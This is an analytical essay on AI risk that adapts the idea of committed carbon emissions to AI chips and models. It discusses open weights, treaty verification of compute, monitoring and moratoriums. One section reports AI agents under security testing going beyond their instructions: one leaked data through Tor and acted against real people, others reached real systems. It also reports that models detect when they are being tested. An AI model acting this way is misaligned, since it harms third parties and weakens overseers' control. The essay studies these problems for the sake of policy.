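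The closed models add little to committed harm as long as their weights stay secret. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and it vets people who want broader access for security work. OpenAI can tighten these restrictions further or withdraw the model. Some attackers will still get access, for example by buying it from illegal resellers, but they lose it when the company closes the account.

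Defenders can also use the months before an equally capable open model appears. AISI describes this lag as preparation time, in which those with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws. If they halved the number of exposed systems every three months, 40% would remain after four months and 20% after seven. Three extra months of delay would halve the targets available to the first people who misuse the open model. The halving time is a guess, and some systems will never be fixed because nobody maintains them. Even so, the calculation shows that the damage from a given model depends heavily on its release date, whereas a ton of CO2 causes nearly the same warming whatever year it enters the atmosphere.

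### AI systems that act against their operators' wishes

The formula so far starts with people who want to cause harm, but harm can also occur when nobody intends it. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent that AISI was testing for hacking ability had gone beyond its instructions. CyberScoop quotes AISI's description of "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

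For harm of this kind, the number of attackers drops out of the formula, and three other quantities take its place:

expected harm = tasks given to agents × chance that an agent acts against instructions × chance that nobody stops it × damage

Of these quantities, only the number of tasks bears some relation to the installed stock of chips. Whether an agent acts against instructions depends on how its developer trained it, and this can vary from one model to the next. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked other people's software without permission more often than OpenAI's previous models did. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests may miss such conduct.

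An inventory of published weights doesn't help much in estimating the risk of losing control of AI. The risk management framework leaves this risk out, citing a lack of substantial evidence that publishing a model makes it worse than keeping the model closed. The models of greatest concern may be ones that a company uses only internally, with broad access to its own systems. These models don't appear in any list of releases, and an outsider counting chips couldn't tell whether a datacenter was running a trustworthy model or a dangerous one.

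Such failures can also happen together. Criminals have different aims and skills, and most fail for different reasons, but a million copies of one model have the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to disobey may well lead many others to do the same. If each task had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a service handling 100 million tasks a day would have about 100 incidents daily, and its staff would soon learn to recognize them. If instead the fault appeared only under some rare condition, the service might run for a year without an incident and then have thousands in an afternoon. The average could be the same in both cases, so the company learns very little from a quiet year about which one it faces.

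## Where the comparison with carbon breaks down

Chips and models don't add up to a meaningful total as neatly as tonnes of CO2 do. There are other objections to estimating AI's commitments in the same way as carbon's, but several of them also apply to carbon, and climate researchers have partly answered those.

### A million weak models

A million copies of a weak model can do a million times the work of one copy if the work splits into separate pieces, such as sorting a million emails. Extra copies help much less with a task that takes one difficult idea. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million attempts will succeed, but the success is only useful if somebody can identify it. If every copy makes the same mistake, the extra attempts don't help.

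It is best to add up only compute. For capability, the maximum matters more than the sum, so an inventory should list the best published model and the most compute that one developer can put into a single training run. Colossus 2, the largest site, has about 4% of the H100-equivalent compute likely to be running worldwide at the end of 2026. Developers can link several sites, but no one can use the world total for one model.

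Some harms begin only past a threshold, as when a small gain in reliability makes a hacking model dangerous. Expected harm can still grow steadily with compute if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units of compute. Each unit then adds one percentage point to the chance of having crossed it, so expected harm grows in proportion to compute even though actual harm would come in one jump. But if tests show that the threshold lies between 60 and 62 units, all of the risk comes from those two units.

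Carbon accounting has similar limits. Hausfather (2021) explains in *Will global warming ‘stop’ as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?* that most of the methane emitted today will be gone from the air after 12 years, so methane doesn't accumulate as CO2 does. A world 3 or 4 °C warmer than before industrialization might also lock in extra warming through processes such as melting permafrost. The simple sum works for CO2 and temperature within a limited range, and researchers handle the rest separately.

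### Harm and defence on the same chips

A coal plant's electricity is useful, but people can get electricity without the CO2. It is harder to separate the good and bad effects of AI chips, because attackers and defenders use the same models. If a group of chips leads to 1,000 break-ins a year and prevents 1,500, the gross total is 1,000 harms, yet removing the chips would add 500 break-ins. If the chips prevented only 600, removing them would avoid 400. An estimate therefore has to include both the break-ins caused and the break-ins prevented, since either number can be larger.

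Erickson et al. counted only "over-committed" carbon emissions, those beyond what a low-carbon path would produce, rather than gross totals. If a country builds two identical coal plants a year when the low-carbon path allows one, it over-commits one plant's lifetime emissions each year. By this measure, the investments expected between 2015 and 2030 would over-commit the world to 270 Gt of CO2, including 200 Gt from coal plants.

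The same subtraction would work for chips if people agreed on a safe path. The low-carbon path was designed to fit a carbon budget of 1,133 Gt from 2012 onward, but there is no comparable budget for compute. Without one, an estimate of "over-committed" compute would mostly reflect its author's opinion of how much compute is safe. Erickson and his co-authors also note that the owner of a gas plant could run it only when demand peaks instead of closing it. Similarly, an AI company can reduce harm without retiring any chips by changing which requests it accepts.

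### When one builder stops and another continues

If one country taxes carbon, some factories may move to a country that doesn't, which economists call leakage. The same can happen with chips:

net reduction = capacity withheld × (1 − share that others build instead)

In a tight market, other buyers can buy nearly all the chips freed by a cancelled datacenter. If a company cancels a site for 100,000 H100e and other buyers take 90% of the chips, the world's stock ends up only 10,000 H100e smaller. A limit on chip production would cause less of this leakage, because competing factories take years to build. Leakage doesn't affect a count of existing chips, but it does affect any claim about how much harm removing them could prevent.

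Between countries, the objection is usually "if we stop, China will continue". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to find out when that reasoning holds. Two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work) or to pause for safety. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The most important quantity is C, the harm from that catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely.

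A simplified version shows how the result depends on C. Suppose the two countries are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a country that races against one that pauses wins 90% of the time (a guess). Catastrophe is possible only if the winner raced. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A country that breaks the pause can expect 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 if C is above about 2. If the rival is already racing, pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only if C is above about 22.

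| Cost of catastrophe relative to a safe win | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Both race |
| 2 to 22 | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects |
| Above 22 | Both pause |

Both countries would be better off in a mutual pause at any positive value of C, but each would be tempted to break it if C is below 2. Roussel and colleagues also describe an unequal case in which the leader pauses and the weaker country races to overtake it. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. The model can't show which row describes the real world, but it does show that "China will continue" is not always a sufficient reason to race. In the middle row, that expectation can also be self-fulfilling, because each country races only if it expects the other to.

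### Figures from interested parties

Much of the evidence about AI comes from companies that profit from it. Cloud companies have a motive to assume long chip lives, developers can attract investors by announcing huge sites, and both may hide who rents what. These motives distort the figures in different directions, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

Carbon data had large gaps too. Davis and Socolow had to estimate the starting year of about 12,000 generators from similar ones, and the retirement year was missing for half of the generators listed as retired. But they could compare their emissions estimates with separate figures from the International Energy Agency. The two differed by up to 42% before 1975 but by no more than 9% after 1985. AI researchers have no equally good second source, since the site records and sales estimates for chips are not fully independent.

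This weakness is tolerable for the chip count, because the assumed life of a chip affects the result more than errors in the sales estimates do. The objection is stronger for claims about what models can do. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, in which technology companies supplied the largest group of witnesses. At one hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that AI would one day help with climate change and cancer, but said current systems couldn't yet. At the next, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification. An estimate of commitments could lose its qualifications in the same way.

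### How people read "locked in"

Committed warming is a discouraging precedent because many news reports presented it as warming that would happen whatever anyone did. Hausfather explains that these reports often confused the constant-composition commitment with the zero-emissions commitment. Models that held the concentration of CO2 constant gave another 0.4 to 0.5 °C of warming over the next few centuries. When researchers cut emissions to zero in 18 newer models, temperatures after 50 years had fallen by an average of 0.03 °C, with individual models ranging from 0.3 °C of cooling to 0.3 °C of warming.

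The misreading affected policy. Matthews and Weaver (2010), in *Committed climate warming*, wrote that the perception of inevitable warming was central to climate-policy discussions. The finding that past warming will persist for at least 1,000 years added to the confusion, and policymakers repeatedly cited it to justify delay, according to Climate Central (2013). Matthews and Solomon (2013) replied in *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* that the permanence of past changes does not make further warming unavoidable. Similarly, nobody can recall the published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that does not make the publication of its successor unavoidable.

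Some consequences of past decisions really are permanent. Frontiers in Science's *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* warns that significant warming remains possible after emissions reach zero, and some estimates put the sea-level rise already locked in at 80 centimetres or more. Leaving such consequences out of an estimate to keep up morale would be dishonest.

It is less clear whether such language makes people give up. Hayes and Clerk tested this on American adults in March 2020 and reported the results in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). One group read that the virus was unstoppable, another read that social distancing worked, and a third read nothing. Among the 851 participants analyzed, the "unstoppable" message made people slightly more fatalistic but left their average support for restrictions unchanged. The message that social distancing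 worked raised support by about a fifth of a standard deviation. More fatalistic people were much less supportive of restrictions, but the causation could run either way, since people who dislike restrictions have a motive to call them useless.

Frightening messages have mixed effects too. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell et al., 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one meant to arouse negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, but it seemed to reduce the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees. Part of that drop may be due to the time the intervention took. The intervention also lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was low or moderate.

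These studies support stating what people can still change alongside what is committed, though they don't test predictions about AI. For example, someone estimating how much computing today's chips will do could add that the chips' owners can still decide what to use them for.

### Who calls AI inevitable

The strongest claims that AI development is inevitable do not depend on installed chips. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies people develop, and in roughly what order. Their evidence includes inventions that several people made independently. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day.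 They concede that societies have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that nuclear power had good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to bring an advantage. They think somebody will build AI that replaces workers because it would bring a large advantage quickly.

Its authors run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and the essay ends with a job advertisement: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, sees a contradiction in recruiting people to bring about something inevitable. That is only partly fair, since the stated aim is to make it happen sooner. His historical objections are better. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, and governments subsidized renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. He also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable if declining to build a technology counts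 as proof that it lacked a decisive advantage. Drago co-founded a company himself and wants engineers to build AI that assists workers. The researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating.

Both sides could be right over different periods. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a technology will arrive eventually, but weak evidence that nobody can delay it. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible. Delays matter a great deal to an estimate covering the next five years, because defenders can use the extra time even if a dangerous model is certain to arrive.

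Claims of inevitability have also influenced lawmakers. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist telling senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Blumenthal saying of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". According to the University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (2026), power over technology is concentrated among interests for whom the appearance of determinism "is convenient". The claim's appeal to companies is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false. A careful inventory of what already exists is poor evidence of inevitability, because today's chips will soon be a small part of the total if growth continues.

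### The Collingridge dilemma and path dependence

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. That year the political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Leach quotes, wrote that once people make the initial commitments, "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes".

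An inventory of commitments leaves out how much people learn while they wait. For example, stopping the one-gigawatt datacenter described earlier wastes $13 billion if it happens before the owner buys equipment, and $41 billion if it happens on opening day. If everyone will know by opening day whether the site is too dangerous to run, the expected cost of waiting is $41 billion multiplied by the chance that it is. That is less than the $13 billion cost of stopping early if the chance is below 32%. The benefits of a safe site would favour waiting even at somewhat higher odds, while a risk that the knowledge comes too late would favour stopping early. The dilemma is worse with published weights because nobody can buy back the copies.

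Erickson and his co-authors, quoting an earlier definition, describe path dependence as "the tendency for past decisions and events to self-reinforce". Coal plants supported mining jobs, engineering skills and political influence, which made the next coal plant more likely. To approximate this effect, Erickson's team compared coal's forecast share of electricity in 2030 on a high-carbon path (44%) with its share on a low-carbon path (23%), a ratio of 1.9. Onshore wind's share would be 5% on the high-carbon path and 11% on the low-carbon path. A high-carbon path therefore also deprives wind power of experience and support it would have gained.

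An inventory of chips can't include alternatives that nobody built. Drago worries that AI that helps workers could become one of them. Companies have a strong reason to make it as long as workers have money to spend on it, but if automation takes too many jobs first, that market could shrink and the alternative might never become competitive. Two datacenters with the same number of chips would look identical in an inventory even if one ran AI that helps workers and the other ran AI that replaces them.

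Both ideas lack quantities and dates. A regulator who knows only that change gets harder with time can't tell whether a rule can wait another year for more study. With an inventory and a growth forecast, the regulator can estimate how many more chips the rule would have to cover after the delay.

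## What rules can do about hardware and models that already exist

A government that wants to limit the damage from an existing coal plant can close it early, make its owner install equipment that cuts emissions, or help people live with a warmer climate. Governments have similar options for AI, but these work less well for published weights than for chips and hosted models. An inspector can switch off a chip or restrict its use, and a company can withdraw a model it hosts. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, governments can do little except limit who runs the model commercially and prepare for its misuse.

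### Finding the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so the United States could bring most of it under a new rule by regulating them. The rule would have to define ownership carefully, because developers or outside investors may own part of the hardware that Epoch AI attributes to a technology company.

The remaining chips are harder to reach. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that of the 20.2 million H100e sold, Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million to a named company. Chinese companies own another 1.12 million, and 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

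If the world's stock keeps growing at its recent pace, a million H100e will be well under 1% of it in three years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a small share can still be dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a ninth of what the 100-billion-weight model in the earlier example needed. Whether such a ban works depends on how many chips are unmonitored, regardless of how many are monitored elsewhere. The table combines their estimates of training time with Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what sites of each size look like.

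| Size of site (H100e) | Power | What an outsider would see | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is very hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 117 days |

Satellite images reliably reveal only datacenters of about 10 megawatts or more. One image classifier found every datacenter above that size in its test and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100e could therefore break the training ban in 12 days while looking like an ordinary commercial building. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

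The limit is also getting less useful, because it depends on power use and chips do about 40% more work per watt each year. A 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100e today could hold about 27,000 in three years, with newer chips. To find smaller sites, inspectors would need sales records, building permits, whistleblowers and interviews with the technicians who install datacenter equipment. They couldn't wait for hidden chips to break, since most would probably still work after five years.

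### Registers and monitored sites

The MIRI draft starts with a register of chip clusters. Within 120 days, each country would have to report every cluster of more than 16 H100e (16 cost around $500,000 in 2025). The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and governments would update it every 90 days. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report a chip as scrap and then repair it.

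The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even against the draft's own schedule. Under that schedule, set out in an appendix, inspectors would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, with two years allowed for the rest. Starting with the largest sites covers most of the compute quickly, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it also gives states more time to hide smaller ones.

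Sites with more than 10,000 H100e could usually stay where they are, with inspectors and monitoring equipment added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move their chips to a monitored site, but could still own and use them remotely. There are few enough large sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters of all kinds above 10 megawatts, which was probably an undercount, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. The estimate for datacenters above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, which is why the draft would require small clusters to be moved instead of inspected in place.

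Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors, but only MIRI's draft would move chips into monitored sites. MIRI's draft also has the strictest training limit. The three other proposals with a limit would ban training runs above 10^25 or 10^27 operations. A higher limit is easier to enforce, since breaking it takes more chips, but it allows more capable models.

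A national government could order registration and inspections on its own territory. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Their draft agreement therefore starts with the United States and China, which would govern it by consensus, and other countries would join later. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could deter and detect forbidden projects in countries that refuse to join. That argument is stronger for future chip supplies than for chips a country already has.

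### Checking how chips are used

Under the draft, registered chips could keep running existing models. Training above 10^22 operations would need a report and approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Inspectors could choose from several kinds of evidence, including cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of the operator's declared work.

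In a rerun, inspectors repeat a random part of the declared work and check that they get the same result. Suppose they divide a site's records into equal segments and rerun 1% of them. A forbidden training run that fills 100 segments would have a 37% chance of escaping detection (0.99^100), and one that fills 500 would have a less than 1% chance. Long training runs are therefore much easier to catch than brief misuse, provided the records are complete.

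To get complete records, inspectors need to see the data that enters and leaves the machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that taps a cluster's network traffic and captures it for later checking, in a way both sides can trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tapping the connections between servers as difficult but feasible, and tapping a chip's links to its own memory as much harder. Taps between servers show less of what the chips are doing than taps on those memory links would.

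Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a large model required moving far more data between chips than running one did, so a site with slow connections could run models for customers but not train large ones efficiently. But researchers are working on ways to train over slow connections, and success would undermine this restriction.

| Measure | Chips already sold | New chips |
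|---|---|---|
| Registers, inspectors, cameras and guarded exits | Yes | Yes |
| Measurements of power, heat and traffic between servers | Yes | Yes |
| Slower connections between servers | Yes | Yes |
| Location checks | Partly, through software updates that owners can refuse | Yes, if built in and always on |
| Secure on-chip meters and remote off-switches | Only after development and a retrofit | After development |
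| Cutting the power | Yes | Yes |

The simplest measures are the closest to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a datacenter as highly feasible in less than two years. By contrast, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones treaty verification needs most (on-chip meters, cryptographic proof of what a chip has trained, and hardware off-switches) were all still in research and development.

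Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip controls to take two to five years to develop, and hope that retrofitting existing chips would then take another one to two. If chips last five years, many of those running now would be near retirement before a retrofit was ready, so measures outside the chip matter more for today's chips. If those measures can't show that a site is obeying the rules, the draft requires its operator to cut the power, with inspectors checking that it stays off.

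### Objections to controlling chips

The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that merely using them would not substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is much harder to defend now, because even by Tadepalli's lower estimate, AI plays a sizable role in speeding up Anthropic's research. A treaty signed now would probably have to include checks on what models are doing as well as on whether anyone is training them.

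Checking how models are used is much harder than checking training. Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. Inspectors would have to look for forbidden work among many legitimate requests, or verify that chips run only approved models. They would also need to monitor small clusters that a training ban could ignore.

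Limits on chips don't stop researchers from finding better methods either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* cataloged 36 improvements used in two leading open models and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. The MIRI draft would let researchers use twice that many without monitoring. The catalog omits failed experiments and later tests at large scale, so developing the improvements took more compute than it shows. But researchers short of chips would also use them more carefully. MIRI's draft also restricts research because limits on chips alone wouldn't prevent such improvements.

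The cost depends mainly on whether chips can keep running. At the earlier figure of about $5,300 in equipment value per H100e-year, leaving all 31 to 42 million H100e idle for a year would waste roughly $160 billion to $220 billion, not counting lost services. Allowing existing models to run would avoid much of that loss, though investors who paid for stronger models could still lose a great deal. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would hurt industry and financial markets, give up benefits from more capable AI and end the American lead.

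They also concede that the draft treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk". Governments would know where the chips are and have inspectors inside private datacenters, and the treaty's governing council might be able to disable chips remotely. As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks or military strikes on sites where someone is trying to build superintelligence. They argue that continuing on the present course is more dangerous, because a company that succeeded in controlling a superintelligence could give one to ten people extraordinary power. To reduce the authoritarian risk, they suggest limiting the inspectors' authority, sharing control between countries and making the system transparent.

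That reply is more persuasive the sooner one expects superintelligence. If it is near, a few years of intrusive inspections could prevent a much worse concentration of power. If it is decades away, governments would gain these powers long before the danger they are meant to prevent, and might use them for something else. The register alone carries far less of this risk than remote off-switches, and it is useful for many kinds of rules.

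### Withdrawing hosted models

A company can stop offering a hosted model without scrapping any hardware, because the same chips can run another model. Withdrawing a model is therefore much cheaper than closing a datacenter, though customers may have to rebuild products that depend on it. But withdrawal doesn't reduce the owner's total compute.

The European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026. *Article 93* lets it request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A request for extra safeguards corresponds to a retrofit, and a withdrawal to early retirement. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide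 annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web, the powers apply to any company offering such a model in the European Union, wherever it is based.

The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page gives providers of general-purpose models that entered the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to meet their obligations. This later deadline applies to models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but not to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Article 93 makes no exception for older models, so the deadline doesn't clearly prevent the Commission from requesting a withdrawal sooner if it sees a serious risk. But the deadline does weaken any case based only on a provider's failure to comply.

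The European Commission is likely to use withdrawal sparingly. It says its AI Office prefers technical discussions with providers and may use its formal powers if those are not sufficient. Staffing could also limit how often it orders withdrawals. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

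Withdrawing a model from Europe would not end its use elsewhere. Even a worldwide withdrawal would not prove that the developer had deleted the model, since training leaves many copies of the weights on different machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A regulator can easily check whether a public service has closed, but would need continuing access to the company's computers to find out whether its staff or AI agents were still using the model. Closing the service may be enough to address the dangers that come from public access, but it isn't enough for a model that could help its developer build a more dangerous successor.

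### Limiting the use of published weights

Since nobody can recall published weights, a rule has to apply to the people and companies that use them. The easiest for regulators to reach are commercial hosts, which run open models for paying customers. A government could forbid hosts to offer a particular model, or require them to block certain requests or verify their customers' identities. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include customer checks for companies that rent out compute.

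The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored chips would also affect the largest open models. Kimi K3's compressed weights need the memory of at least 18 H100s, and an owner could keep only 16 without monitoring. But this isn't a dependable barrier, because some newer chips have more memory for the same computing speed, and a patient user could run the model slowly on other hardware. Smaller models need far fewer chips, and Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on an unmonitored cluster.

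Rules on professional use are easier to enforce, because companies can be found, audited and penalized. A bank would probably stop using a forbidden model but a criminal gang wouldn't, so a ban could help attackers by taking a useful tool away from defenders. A ban makes more sense when the professional use is itself the danger, for example if a model makes unreliable medical decisions.

Governments could also try to stop people from making a published model more capable. Scher and colleagues accept that they can't prevent people from using the model, but their draft would ban further training above 10^23 operations. The ban would make large improvements, like Moonshot's upgrade of K3, harder if they exceeded that limit. However, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach the limit in 73 days. People could also still use better tools that need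 no training.

### The lag as preparation time

The remaining option is to make misuse less harmful by preparing before open-weight models catch up with the best closed models. AISI describes this lag as preparation time. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview followed this approach and gave defenders about six months before the best open model reached a similar level.

Defenders can use only part of the lag to protect systems, because they first have to get access to the closed model, find the flaws and write the repairs before users can install them. Suppose this preparation takes three months, and half of the remaining vulnerable systems install the repairs each month after that. Half would still be vulnerable when the open model appears if the lag is four months, but only about 6% if it is seven. Under these assumptions, giving defenders access a month earlier helps as much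 as delaying the open model by a month, and governments and developers can often arrange early access without restricting anyone's release.

Events in 2026 suggest that defenders are finding flaws faster than users are installing repairs. The AI-assisted attacks that increased that autumn relied on known weaknesses, and Lee's Firefox test showed that attackers can exploit a fix before users receive it. Finding more flaws will therefore help less than automatic updates, faster delivery of published fixes, and money for old software that nobody maintains. Governments could require automatic updates and faster delivery for products they buy, and could fund work on the old software. This evidence doesn't show how many attacks the repairs prevented, so we can't tell from it whether defenders are falling behind overall.

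Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another kind of preparation. Companies that make the DNA can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model helped plan an attack, and it doesn't require millions of people to install an update. However, nearly every supplier has to take part. If 90% of suppliers screened their orders, they would stop most people who chose a supplier at random, but few who looked for one that doesn't screen. A government can require screening within its borders, while closing the remaining gaps takes cooperation between countries.

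In biology, the right time to act is hard to judge because a careful laboratory trial can take as long as open models take to catch up. Bengio and colleagues call this general problem an "evidence dilemma" because early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. DNA screening is a good candidate for early action because it also protects against attackers who don't use AI, so it would still be useful if models turn out to give attackers little help.

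Scher and colleagues doubt that adaptation can be enough. They expect some technologies to favour attackers permanently, and others, including hacking, to favour them until defenders catch up. The attacks of late 2026 fit the prediction of a temporary advantage. The prediction of a permanent one is a judgment about technologies that mostly don't exist yet. They call it "overwhelmingly likely" but give no estimate. If Scher and colleagues are right about even one such technology, repairs and screening would reduce the damage from today's models but could not make every future release safe.

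## What rules can do about what is not yet built or released

If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips that have not been made yet will supply about 94% of it three years from now. Governments can still influence how many of those chips are made, where they are installed, what developers train on them and which weights developers publish. As of December 2026, the United States restricted chip exports and three states had laws on the most capable models, but Congress had passed none of its main bills on them.

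### Chip production and exports

A cap on chip production would directly slow the growth of compute, and producers not covered by it would need years to build competing factories. If governments held output at its 2026 level of about 32 million H100e a year, total sales by the end of 2029 would reach about 148 million H100e, compared with 914 million if growth continued. But existing chips would keep running, and developers would keep finding better ways to use them.

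MIRI wants its proposed treaty to include control of chip factories. American law so far limits who can buy advanced chips but not how many chips companies can make. If production were capped, chip companies would lose most of their expected growth, and everyone else would pay more for computing.

The United States has applied export controls to advanced AI chips since 2022. The controls mainly change who owns the chips, because in a tight market other buyers take nearly all of those that China can't have. Smuggling also weakens the controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed, and he said he had been unaware of the diversion. Nvidia has long argued that the controls encourage Chinese companies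 to develop their own chips. Supporters want to preserve the American lead, and a longer lead would also make it less risky for the United States to slow down alone.

### Construction permits and moratoriums

Local governments can refuse a permit for one datacenter or temporarily halt all new ones with a moratorium. Many voters would approve. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which 71% of American adults opposed AI datacenters in their area. In a Pew survey, 54% called datacenters mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. The site also lists eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects and 96 that are operating or under construction, but neither list is complete.

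St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new datacenters in August 2025 after residents fought a large project. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on large datacenters, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project in the town of Jay. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that moratoriums matter less than people think. They count 60 GW of datacenters under construction worldwide and expect 50 GW to open in 2027. Forty campuses account for more than 24 GW of that, and most are over half built, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place. A halt to new permits would not stop them. If all 50 GW were for AI and used chips 40% more efficient than those in today's largest sites, they would hold about 77 million H100e, more than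 the 50 to 67 million required for growth of 2.6 times in 2027. They also think that memory and processor chips could become scarcer than buildings in 2027 and 2028, in which case a limit on buildings would have even less effect.

But the same figures suggest that a broad moratorium would matter a great deal from 2028. If 50 of the 60 GW opened in 2027, a worldwide halt to new construction would leave only about 10 GW to open in all later years. A moratorium's effect always comes late because large sites take a year or more to build. Owners could still put newer chips into existing buildings. At recent rates of improvement, this would let capacity grow by about 40% a year on the same electricity, far below 2.6-fold growth.

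SemiAnalysis is therefore probably right about scattered local moratoriums and about 2027. A developer who loses one county can build in another. That may satisfy the residents who wanted to protect their water or electricity bills, but someone who wants less AI computing in the world needs a rule that covers most of the places where companies could build.

### Tradable compute permits

Christoph proposes a cap on compute for large training runs, modelled on the European Union's carbon market. A regulator would decide which runs count as high-stakes, set a compute total for each period and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with weaker safeguards would need more permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and revenue from auctioning permits could pay for auditors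 in poorer countries.

Suppose each permit covers 10^24 operations and a developer plans a run of 10^26, which would require 100 permits. A risk multiplier of 0.5 would reduce that to 50, and a multiplier of 2 would raise it to 200. This rewards safety work, but if every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, actual training compute could be twice the nominal cap.

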